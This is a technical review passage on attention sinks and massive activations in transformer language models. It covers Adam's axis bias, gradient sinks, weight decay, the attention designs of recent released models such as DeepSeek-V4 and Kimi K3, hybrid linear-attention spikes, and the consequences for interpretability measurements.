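### Adam and the axes of the residual stream

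The architecture gives little reason for large values to lie in single dimensions. Ignoring RMSNorm's learned gains, one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing what the model computes. This would turn a giant value in one dimension into moderate values in many.

The usual optimizer does not share this symmetry. Adam divides the average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. In the AdamW version, the update is

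$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\bar{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}} + \epsilon} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and the bars stand for running averages. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount, so it points 39 degrees away from the direction of the gradient. If one axis had pointed along the gradient, Adam would have followed the gradient exactly. The result of training with Adam therefore depends on the axes, unlike the result of plain gradient descent.

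McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, credit this explanation to Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic, who ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes in 2023. Kaul and colleagues (2024) also linked the large values to Adam and proposed a variant, OrthoAdam. In the largest test that McClendon and colleagues cite, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimizer that does not favour particular axes and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

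Despite this result, the model may still have unusually long vectors. A vector of length 2,500 has a massive activation if all its length lies in one dimension, but if the length is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each entry has a magnitude of only about 39. After RMSNorm, the direction of either vector hardly depends on its smaller components, so either could supply a constant key for a sink. A different optimizer could remove massive activations as researchers define them, and make the model easier to compress, without removing their function.

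The random seed seems to determine which dimensions become large. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed. The three largest values at the sink token were in dimensions 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no overlap. In the first version, these dimensions took the top three places by about step 4,000 and kept them until training ended at step 143,000.

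### Gradient sinks

Adam may explain why large values align with single dimensions, but not why they appear at the first token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes an explanation based on backpropagation, which calculates how each part of the model should change to reduce the loss.

Gradients flow backward through the same attention weights that carry information forward, so the gradient at the sink's value vector is a weighted sum over all later tokens, as in the analysis of gated attention. Suppose 2,000 later tokens each give the sink half of their attention. A component shared by all their gradients grows by a factor of 1,000 in this sum, while components that vary independently partly cancel and grow by a factor of only about 22. The sink's value vector therefore receives a very strong training signal even if the gradients from later tokens have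 only a small component in common.

Chen and colleagues call a token with such a concentrated gradient a gradient sink. They measured the gradient at the normalized input to attention and compared the first token with the next 31. In the 0.1- and 1-billion-parameter models they trained, and in released Qwen, Llama and GLM models, the median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. The excess comes mainly through the value vectors and less through the keys. The first token's query has no gradient, because that token can attend only to itself whatever its query is.

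A massive activation weakens this signal on its way back to earlier layers. RMSNorm gives the same output for $h$ and $2h$, so a nudge of a given size changes the output half as much when the vector is twice as long. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert \le \frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\, \lVert \nabla_{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)} L \rVert.$$

For a 4,096-dimensional vector with one entry of 2,000, the root mean square is about 31, so the bound is about 31 times lower than for a vector of ones. This reduction is of the same order of magnitude as the excess gradient at the first token. In the paper's measurements, the attention block amplified gradients most, and RMSNorm reduced them most, at the tokens with the largest activations, and the total gradient in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer.

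These measurements alone are also consistent with massive activations appearing for some other reason and happening to shrink gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models with V-scale, a component that weakens the gradient through the value vectors. Massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control model where they changed only the backward pass.

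The experiments with Dynamic Tanh can't separate the two accounts, because it prevents a giant entry from either shrinking the other entries in the forward pass or weakening their gradients in the backward pass. The backward-only control left outlier-driven rescaling available, yet massive activations mostly disappeared. This favours the gradient account for massive activations at the first token. It provides little evidence about outlier dimensions, which are large at nearly all tokens, including those without a concentrated gradient.

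The gradient account also reverses the causal order found in trained Llama models, where an early massive activation helps produce the sink. Both orders can be true, since the sink may create the gradient that makes the activation grow during training, and the model may then learn to use the activation to maintain the sink. Kim and colleagues found that gated attention weakens both the sink and its gradient, so it may break this cycle at two points.

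McClendon and colleagues tested the predicted inverse relation between vector size and gradient by deleting large dimensions one at a time in a 51-million-parameter model. The product of gradient and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But deleting the largest dimension changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not changed.

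### Growth, peak and weight decay

The inequality of Chen and colleagues explains why a large activation could be useful, but it sets no upper limit on the activation's size. McClendon and colleagues studied what stops the growth. The subtitle of their paper contains the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth", which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it.

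The results of both studies show weight decay opposing activation growth, and the subtitle misdescribes its effect. McClendon and colleagues trained their 51-million-parameter model for another 8,000 steps from a point near the peak of its activations. Without weight decay, the median activation size kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also decreased.

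The growth comes from the loss gradient after Adam rescales it. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient pushes the weights that write the large values upwards at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. Because this gradient is small but persistent, Adam's rescaling enlarges it enough to outweigh the decay.

The researchers describe the peak with a simple balance. Let $m$ be the size of the massive activation, and suppose that the upward push weakens in proportion to $1/m$ while decay strengthens in proportion to $m$:

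$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{m} - \lambda m, \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}.$$

According to the equation, quadrupling the weight decay should halve the peak. The peaks roughly followed this rule in runs with $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.4, and there was no peak without decay. This is limited evidence for the equation, because the researchers chose the $1/m$ term to fit these peaks. Growth before the peak is better evidence. While decay is still negligible, the equation predicts growth proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, and the weights that write the large value grew at that rate.

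The balance does not explain the later decline, because at the usual decay of 0.1 the norm of these weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why.

The large values also become concentrated in fewer dimensions during training. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. Deleting all three at step 16,000 reduced attention to the sink by 0.08, about three times the total reduction from deleting each one separately, so each can partly compensate for the others. However, when Li clamped the same three dimensions in the finished model, attention to the first token rose by about 0.07. The deletion test used one text and Li's test used eight, so the role of these dimensions in Pythia's sink remains unclear.

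Other training settings also move sinks and massive activations in different directions. These results are from the 7-billion-parameter study:

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| No lowering of the learning rate during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
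| Much longer averaging of squared gradients in Adam | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than triples the largest activation and weakens the sinks. Gu and colleagues likewise found stronger sinks with more weight decay, up to a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink ratio indicates how well training has gone, but the model in the fourth row is an exception, with more sinks and worse predictions than the baseline.

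Doubling the training data halved the largest activation and raised the sink ratio by 17 percentage points. The Qwen team saw a similar decline in their 24-billion-parameter model, where the largest values rose quickly and then shrank as the learning rate fell. With PreAffine, this early rise ended sooner, probably because the trained multipliers took over the role of the large values, and with GatedNorm it never occurred. Sinks can strengthen while the activations shrink because, once the giant entries dominate the vector, their size hardly affects the sink's key.

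## Released models with redesigned attention

Since 2025, several laboratories have built these changes into models that anyone can download. OpenAI gave its gpt-oss models a learned sink logit. Alibaba's Qwen team used gated attention in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 and replaced most of the softmax layers with linear ones that need less compute. DeepSeek-V4 has a sink logit, compressed attention and a wider residual stream. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has mostly linear layers, a few gated softmax layers, and connections through which each layer takes input selectively from earlier outputs.

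These models are much larger than the models that researchers retrain for controlled experiments, so they show whether the same changes work at full scale. But they also differ from older models in data, size and training method, so comparing them with older models can't isolate the effect of one change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't check whether those models have sinks or massive activations.

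### Outlier dimensions outlast massive activations

In their 2026 study of residual sinks, Qiu and colleagues ran four released models on the same texts and recorded the attention weights and residual streams in every layer.

| Model | Attention | Sink on first token | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Ordinary softmax | Strong | Above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 | Yes, including 1423 |
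| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated softmax and linear layers | Weaker | None prominent, maximum 38.5 | Yes, including 1572 |
| gpt-oss | Softmax with a sink logit | Largely gone | None | Yes |

The gpt-oss result matches the small retraining experiments in which a learned key bias removed massive activations. The proposed role of outlier dimensions is to rescale the vector inside RMSNorm. Neither new design gives the model another way to do this, so it makes sense that outlier dimensions remain.

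The study's plots average over all layers, which would hide a value that is large in only a few of them. It isn't clear whether the maximum of 38.5 in Qwen3-Next was measured before or after this averaging. The team's 2-billion-parameter training runs suggest that the question matters, because they test the two main changes in Qwen3-Next separately. The models that mix attention types have one softmax attention layer for every three linear attention layers.

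| Attention layers | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| All softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| All softmax, gated | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Mixed | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Mixed, gated | 1,100 | 1.921 |
| All linear | 510 | 1.933 |

Both changes lower the largest activation without raising the loss. But the model with both changes still has an activation of 1,100, almost 30 times the figure for Qwen3-Next. Either the averaging hides larger values in Qwen3-Next, or something else about its design or training keeps its activations small.

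Qiu and colleagues report that the all-linear model, which has no softmax attention, has outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Outlier dimensions therefore don't require softmax attention. When they added GatedNorm, which rescales the normalized vector directly, the model's largest activation fell from 510 to 110.

### First-token attention in gpt-oss-20b

Wang measured the share of attention that goes to the sink logit in gpt-oss-20b, using eight passages of 1,024 tokens. The share averages 48% in the 12 layers that use sliding-window attention, where a token can attend only to recent tokens, and 34% in the other 12, which use full attention. Heads in this model therefore leave a large part of their attention unused, as they do in models with ordinary sinks.

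Six of the full-attention layers still give the first token between 9% and 17% of their attention. Uniform attention over 1,024 tokens would give it about 0.7% on average, so these layers give it roughly 12 to 23 times as much. The sliding-window layers give it only 0.3%, but this is weak evidence that the sink has gone, because the first token is outside the window for most tokens in a long passage.

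Wang argues that these six layers use the first token's content, because its value vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as a typical one, whereas in an ordinary sink it is unusually short. In his own 350-million-parameter models, the first token's value vector was 0.36 times the typical length with ordinary softmax and 1.01 times with a sink logit. The measurement rules out the usual explanation for these layers, that heads attend to the first token in order to output almost nothing. It doesn't show that they use the token's content, since a long value vector could also add the same constant to every token. Changing the first token and checking whether its value vector changes would help to distinguish the two.

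The main text of the Qwen comparison describes attention sinks as absent from gpt-oss's real tokens, but the caption to the main figure attributes some degree of sink to all four models. A sink logit evidently takes over most of the first token's role in gpt-oss, but not all of the attention that token receives.

### Heads that stay mostly idle

If sinks exist because many heads often have nothing to add, those heads should remain idle in models that have another way to switch them off. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, tested this by measuring how active each head is under three kinds of attention. For ordinary attention and for a sink logit, they defined a head's activity at token $t$ as the attention that does not go to the sink:

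$$G_t = 1 - A_{t,\text{sink}}.$$

For gated attention, $G_t$ is the gate itself. Averaging $G_t$ over many tokens gives one value per head, and the imbalance in how much a layer's heads contribute is the standard deviation of these values divided by their mean. For example, two heads with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.4 and an imbalance of 0.8.

In Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, a few heads are active most of the time and many are almost always nearly idle. When the researchers trained their own models, this imbalance grew early and then levelled off, whichever kind of attention the model used. Uneven use of heads therefore depends less on the attention design than the first-token sink does, and the persistence of the imbalance supports the view that sinks switch heads off.

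Fu and colleagues call the imbalance "head collapse" and regard it as wasted capacity. A low average doesn't establish that, since some heads are useful only on a few tokens. Their retraining experiments are better evidence. Penalizing uneven use improved models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, which suggests that at least some of the imbalance is unnecessary.

They also report that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduces performance in models with ordinary attention. This result supports theories in which the first token switches heads off or limits mixing more than theories in which it supplies a tag or a reference point. The result doesn't apply to sinks later in the text.

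### Spikes before softmax layers

Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are hybrids, which means that they combine softmax attention with linear attention. A linear layer doesn't compare the current token with every earlier one. It stores what it has read in a memory matrix $M$ of fixed size. In a basic version, with $F_t$ controlling how much of the old memory remains, the layer computes

$$M_t = M_{t-1}F_t + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t\,q_t.$$

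In a linear attention layer, the compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The weights also don't have to sum to one, so the layer can produce an output close to zero without a sink.

If massive activations exist mainly to support softmax sinks, a hybrid model should have them only around its softmax layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They examined models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters and five kinds of linear attention layer. In each text, they identified the token that received the most attention across the softmax layers and recorded its largest activation after every layer.

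In models with one softmax layer in every 12, this value peaked immediately before the softmax layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases. Each softmax layer follows 11 linear layers, so a peak at a random linear layer would fall in that position about 9% of the time. In one model, layer 11 wrote a large value into a single dimension, and the token became a sink in the softmax layer that followed. The softmax layer then cancelled most of the value by adding one of opposite sign. A conventional transformer goes through the same steps, but most of its layers lie between the first step and the last.

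The spikes merge when softmax layers are closer together. For the models with 1.3 billion parameters, the next table shows how much of a spike remains in the linear layers between two softmax layers, as a percentage of the smaller neighbouring spike. For example, if the spikes are 400 and 500 and the value between them is 100, the table gives 25%.

| Linear layer | One softmax layer in 12 | One in 6 | One in 3 |
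|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 18.8% | 60.0% | 85.4% |
| HGRN | 7.2% | 40.2% | 92.5% |
| GLA | 27.3% | 51.7% | 88.0% |
| DeltaNet | 23.1% | 44.6% | 84.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.4% | 26.6% | 77.8% |

When one layer in three uses softmax attention, the large value hardly falls before the next softmax layer. The long plateau in Llama models looks like the limiting case, where every layer uses softmax and the value has no time to fall.

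These observations come from finished models, so the researchers also trained 24-layer models from scratch, each with a single softmax layer, and changed only the position of that layer. The spike moved with the layer and was already visible after 1 billion training tokens. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of released models because it shows that the position of the softmax layer determines where the spike appears.

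Adding a gate to the softmax layer made the spike much smaller but left a low peak in the same place. Removing the existing gates from the linear layers made the spike only moderately larger, even though there are many more linear layers. A gate therefore has most of its effect where softmax creates the need for a sink, as gating experiments in ordinary transformers suggest.

### The pattern in large hybrids

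Su, Sun and colleagues found spikes and plateaus in 12 released models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Nemotron-H and Zamba2 use Mamba layers, as Jamba does, so the pattern isn't limited to one kind of linear layer. The spikes' positions were more stable than their sizes. For example, the base and chat versions of Kimi Linear had spikes of different sizes in nearly the same layers.

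Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated softmax layer, and it also has both spikes and plateaus. The Qwen team reports that the similar Qwen3-Next has no prominent massive activations, but both findings could be right because the hybrid study identifies a spike by its shape across layers, with no minimum size. A value that rises from 5 to 30 before each softmax layer would count as a spike, though it is far below the 2024 threshold of 100 for a massive activation. The method also always selects some token as the sink, however weak the sink is. Gating may have reduced these values to a size that causes few practical problems, while leaving in place the process that produces them.

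To find out whether the spikes matter, the researchers edited six Gated DeltaNet hybrids without retraining them. In one test, they set the four largest values at the first token to zero before every softmax layer. In another, they kept those values high in the linear layers between softmax layers, which turned separate spikes into a plateau. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Test | Unaltered | Spikes deleted | Spikes connected |
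|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.13% | 66.78% | 70.10% |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 37.78% | 32.02% | 42.19% |
| SWDE (facts from web pages) | 35.57% | 16.06% | 37.72% |
| NIAH-3 (finding a hidden item) | 36.93% | 4.27% | 37.13% |
| Average of ten tasks | 51.63% | 29.43% | 52.43% |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 11.63 | 20.10 | 11.62 |

Deleting the spikes harms retrieval from the text far more than it harms answers to common-sense questions, which suggests that it mainly disrupts the softmax layers. The experiments on Llama 2 showed that zeroing large values is a misleading test by itself. In two of the six models, the researchers also replaced the spikes with the average of the same dimension. Retrieval again got worse, while deleting four random values had little effect. But this average is low enough to remove the spike, whereas the averages that did no harm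 in Llama 2 were high. The results from the hybrid models therefore don't show that a spike carries information about the text.

In another control, the researchers deleted a spike's giant value while holding RMSNorm's divisor fixed, and substantial damage remained. Deleting the value normally makes RMSNorm enlarge the rest of the vector, but that change alone can't explain the damage. The large value must also matter directly, most likely because it forms the sink's key.

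More surprisingly, connecting the spikes raised average accuracy on four retrieval tests from 35.28% to 37.08%, while doing the same with random dimensions had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the edit makes a hybrid's activations more like those of an ordinary transformer, but that doesn't explain why the linear layers should benefit. A persistent giant value would make normalization shrink the first token's other entries, so the linear layers might store less of that token in their limited memory, though nobody has tested this. The edit needs values from an earlier, ordinary run of the model, so it isn't yet a practical way to improve retrieval.

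### DeepSeek-V4 and the limits on a sink

The developers' own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, that can read texts of a million tokens. Their attention layers merge the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers merge a moderate number of tokens per entry and let each query read only the entries that match it best. Others merge many more tokens per entry and let each query read all the entries. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. Every head has a learned sink logit, which, according to the report, lets the head's total attention fall close to zero.

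Another feature of the design should make an ordinary sink difficult to form. Each stored entry serves as both key and value, and the model applies RMSNorm to it just before attention. An ordinary sink has a key that matches most queries and a value close to zero, but here the value is the same vector as the key, and its roughly fixed length keeps it from being close to zero. A head could still ignore such an entry if its output matrix removed the entry's direction. The sink logit is a much simpler way to turn a head off, so the model probably relies on that instead. Attention to the first token could still be high for other reasons, and no measurements of it appear to have been published.

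DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual stream. In place of one vector per token it keeps several in parallel, and each block mixes them:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $X_l$ holds one stream in each row. $A_l$ combines the streams into the input for block $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the block's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the existing streams. The entries of $B_l$ are never negative, and each of its rows and columns sums to one. If two streams have values of 2,000 and 0 in some dimension, and $B_l$ keeps three quarters of each stream and exchanges one quarter, the values become 1,500 and 500. Mixing can spread a massive activation over the streams, but it doesn't change the total across them, so the activation can persist until a later block cancels it. Researchers who look for massive activations in this model will have to decide whether to measure each stream or the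 combined input to each block.

DeepSeek also used a different optimizer, Muon, to train most of DeepSeek-V4's weights. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all of the update's perpendicular directions. Rotating the matrix rotates the update, so Muon lacks Adam's bias toward single dimensions. If Adam is the main reason that large values line up with single dimensions, DeepSeek-V4 should have fewer outlier dimensions. However, DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the RMSNorm gains, so some of that bias could remain.

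*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later report, describes a model that has 552 billion parameters in its main network and stores most of its compressed entries in a 4-bit format. Each entry has 512 numbers, and normalization limits its length to about 22.6, so no number in it can be larger than that. The largest number the developers observed during training was around 10. This is a noticeable outlier, since a typical number is about 1, but it is far below the values in the thousands found in the residual streams of older models. The figure covers only the stored entries, which normalization would keep small even if the residual stream had massive activations.

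### Kimi K3 and attention over depth

Kimi K3 changes almost every part of the model that earlier explanations of sinks depend on. According to Rizwan and colleagues, most layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and the remaining global layers use gated softmax attention with compressed keys and values. Kimi's previous trillion-parameter model used softmax attention in every layer.

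*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule for Kimi Delta Attention. With $D_t$ for a diagonal matrix of decay factors and $\beta_t$ for the strength of the update, the memory becomes

$$M_t = M_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\big(v_t - M_{t-1}D_t k_t\big)k_t^{\top}.$$

The layer first fades each key dimension of its memory at a separate rate. It then compares the new value with what the faded memory would return for this key, and stores part of the difference. For example, a one-dimensional memory of 0.8 with a decay factor of 0.5 fades to 0.4. If the key and value are both 1, the difference is 0.6, and an update strength of 0.5 adds half of it, making the new memory 0.7. With an update strength of zero, the layer stores nothing about the token. The layer doesn't use softmax, so the usual cause of ordinary sinks is absent from this part of the model.

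K3 also replaces the running sum of the residual stream with Attention Residuals, in which each block reads a weighted average of earlier outputs. If $o_i$ is one of these outputs and $q_\ell$ is a learned query for reading point $\ell$, the input is

$$h_\ell = \sum_i \alpha_{\ell,i}\,o_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_j)\big)}.$$

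A later block can therefore reduce a massive activation by giving little weight to the output that contains it. A value of 2,000 contributes only 100 at a weight of 0.05. However, K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and adds up the outputs within each block in the ordinary way, so a large value could still persist for about a dozen layers.

In the new connections, a layer's weights over earlier outputs must sum to one, a constraint that K3 otherwise mostly avoids. A layer must therefore put weight on some earlier output even when none is useful, so a sink could in principle form on an early output instead of an early token. Wang cites work by Luo and colleagues (2026) in which adding an empty option to the softmax over earlier outputs made Attention Residuals more stable.

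According to Rizwan and colleagues, K3's report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or massive activations. The hybrid study didn't measure K3 either. The closest model it covers is Kimi Linear, which also combines Kimi Delta Attention with global softmax layers and has spikes before those layers. K3 has gates and different residual connections, so it may not have the same pattern.

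The only existing internal measurement of K3 is of its weights. In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Jonathan Su (2026) examined the 186 learned queries that select among earlier outputs, after multiplying them by the RMSNorm gains. Each query has 7,168 dimensions, but its weight is so concentrated that the effective number is about 603, or 8.4%. Some dimensions therefore have far more influence than others on which outputs K3 reads. These may not be outlier dimensions, because a dimension with a large query weight can have ordinary activations. Since K3's weights are public, researchers could check by running text through the model and recording the size of each dimension's activations wherever the model reads earlier outputs.

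## Use in interpretability research: what carries over between models

Attention sinks and large activations have distorted some of the standard measurements that interpretability researchers use to explain how models compute their outputs. They have also helped researchers explain some model behaviour, such as why some models fail when asked to repeat one word many times. Most of this work used models with ordinary softmax attention, so parts of it need revising for newer designs.

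### A few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which for vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ dimensions is

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Each dimension contributes one term, so a dimension with very large values can outweigh all the others. Suppose three tokens have the vectors A = (20, 1, 1), B = (20, −1, −1) and C = (2, 1, 1). In the two ordinary dimensions, A matches C and is the opposite of B.

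| Pair | All dimensions | Without the first | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| A and C | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Before standardization, A looks closer to B when all dimensions are included. Standardization subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the three tokens. This puts A closer to C while keeping the first dimension.

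In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this effect in four transformers on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The last column shows how much of the variation in similarity can still be predicted after the three dimensions that contribute most are removed. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is included for comparison.

| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from largest dimension | Variation explained without top three |
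|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 15.0% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.3% |

Because of these dominant dimensions, earlier researchers wrongly concluded that late layers lose much of the information about word meaning. After standardization, similarities agreed better with human ratings in almost every layer, and late layers did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean was not enough on its own in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant dimensions there also vary widely between tokens.

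The dominant dimensions respond strongly to periods and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Massive activations would produce this pattern, although the term came later.

Zeroing the dominant dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, but Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing last-layer outliers lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by almost 18 points. For comparing vectors, it is therefore safer to standardize a copy of them than to change the model.

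### The first token in attention maps and sparse autoencoders

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to the others. According to Su and colleagues, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. A reader could easily conclude that the first word matters most.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector gives a better estimate of the token's contribution. If the first token gets 80% of the attention but its value vector has a length of 0.1, its weighted contribution is 0.08. If the other tokens share the remaining 20% and have value vectors of length 1, their combined contribution is 0.20, so the first token's share falls from 80% to 29%. This estimate still ignores that value vectors can cancel one another.

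Fu and colleagues ran a more direct test by setting the first token's value vectors to zero in two models. They called the loss negligible, but their results for Qwen3 8B contradict this.

| Model | Heads changed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 75.42 | 74.97 | 70.36 |
| | All | 50.27 | 61.02 | 64.10 |
| | Only those with strong sinks | 75.46 | 76.32 | 70.38 |
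| Qwen3 14B | None | 79.05 | 78.84 | 66.91 |
| | All | 74.67 | 75.76 | 65.90 |
| | Only those with strong sinks | 79.05 | 79.78 | 67.09 |

The heads with strong sinks give the first token more than 75% of their attention on average and evidently don't depend on its content. In some of the other heads, the first token supplies something that Qwen3 8B needs, though this could be a constant rather than information about the text. The experiment therefore supports the no-op account for heads with strong sinks, but not for every head.

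Massive activations can also disrupt the training of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features. These autoencoders learn mainly by reducing the squared error between the original vector and its reconstruction. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141, so an autoencoder that always outputs the mean for this value has an average squared error of about 19,900 on it. An ordinary token with 4,096 entries of 0.2 has a squared length of only 164. In a 100-token text, the error at the first token could therefore exceed the total error from reconstructing the other 99 as zeros.

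Training would then favour features that track small variations in the massive activation, even though Llama 2 works just as well when researchers replace the activation with its average. Leaving the first token out of the training data avoids this, but in Llama 2 7B the first period or line break must also be left out. Gurnee and colleagues took a similar precaution when they matched universal neurons. The calculation gives a reason for this special handling, but measuring how much it improves the features would require an experiment.

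### Why some models fail to repeat a word

When asked to repeat a word many times, some models start correctly and then produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the circuit that produces attention sinks.

Suppose a prompt has $k$ tokens before the repetition starts, and a token then appears $n$ times. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the opening receives

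$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

With 20 opening tokens and 1,000 repeats, the opening tokens get about 2% of the head's attention. The repeats all have the same value vector in the first layer, so the head's output is nearly what it would be if the token stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeat becomes indistinguishable from a single token as the number of repeats, $n$, grows. The step-up layer then gives the repeats massive activations, as it does for a first token, and later layers attend to them as sinks.

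The researchers found the neurons responsible in four models. Layers are counted from 1.

| Model | Repeats needed for a sink | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

The later analysis by Mao and colleagues points to the same neurons in Llama 2 7B, and to neurons 198 and 2427 in DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama model, so this part of the circuit probably survives further training. But researchers have to locate it again in each separately trained model.

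Zeroing these neurons shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeats in all four models. To repair the models, the researchers copied a neuron's low activity at the second token to all later positions, which left the normal sink on the first token intact. Across five benchmarks, the repair changed Llama 2's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mistral's accuracy fell on all five, by up to 1.11 points. There is strong evidence that the neurons make the vectors long, but only a few example outputs support the claim that the repair restores correct repetition.

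Some words, including "dust" and "bit", did not become sinks in Llama 2 at any number of repeats tested. They may need more repeats, since nearly every token in the vocabulary triggers a massive activation when it comes first in this model, and the proof covers only the limit of infinite repetition.

The proof also requires that position affect only queries and keys. It therefore doesn't cover GPT-2, whose position vectors keep repeated tokens distinct.

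### Compressed representations in middle layers

In the middle layers of many models, a text's token vectors seem to occupy fewer directions than in earlier or later layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that massive activations cause both this compression and attention sinks.

A simple calculation shows why massive activations should cause compression. Take the grid of residual-stream vectors at one layer, with a row $h_t$ for each token, and let $\sigma_i$ be its singular values. The share of the grid's total squared size in direction $i$ is $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, and the effective number of directions is

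$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The largest share can't be smaller than the first token's part of the total:

$$p_1 \ge \frac{\lVert h_1 \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose 100 tokens each have 4,096 entries near 1, except for one entry of 2,000 in the first token. The first token then accounts for 91% of the sum of the squared entries, which limits the effective number of directions to about 2.1 out of a possible 100.

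Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the account in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Compression and attention sinks appeared together when the beginning-of-text token developed an extreme norm, and the results of ablations matched the account's predictions. They propose that early layers mix information broadly across tokens, middle layers compute with little mixing, and late layers refine selected information.

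Without the first row, the vectors for the other 99 tokens in the example may spread across as many directions as before, so the calculation does not imply that the middle layers contain less information about the text. Repeating the measurement without the first token would distinguish compression of the text's representation from the effect of one large vector.

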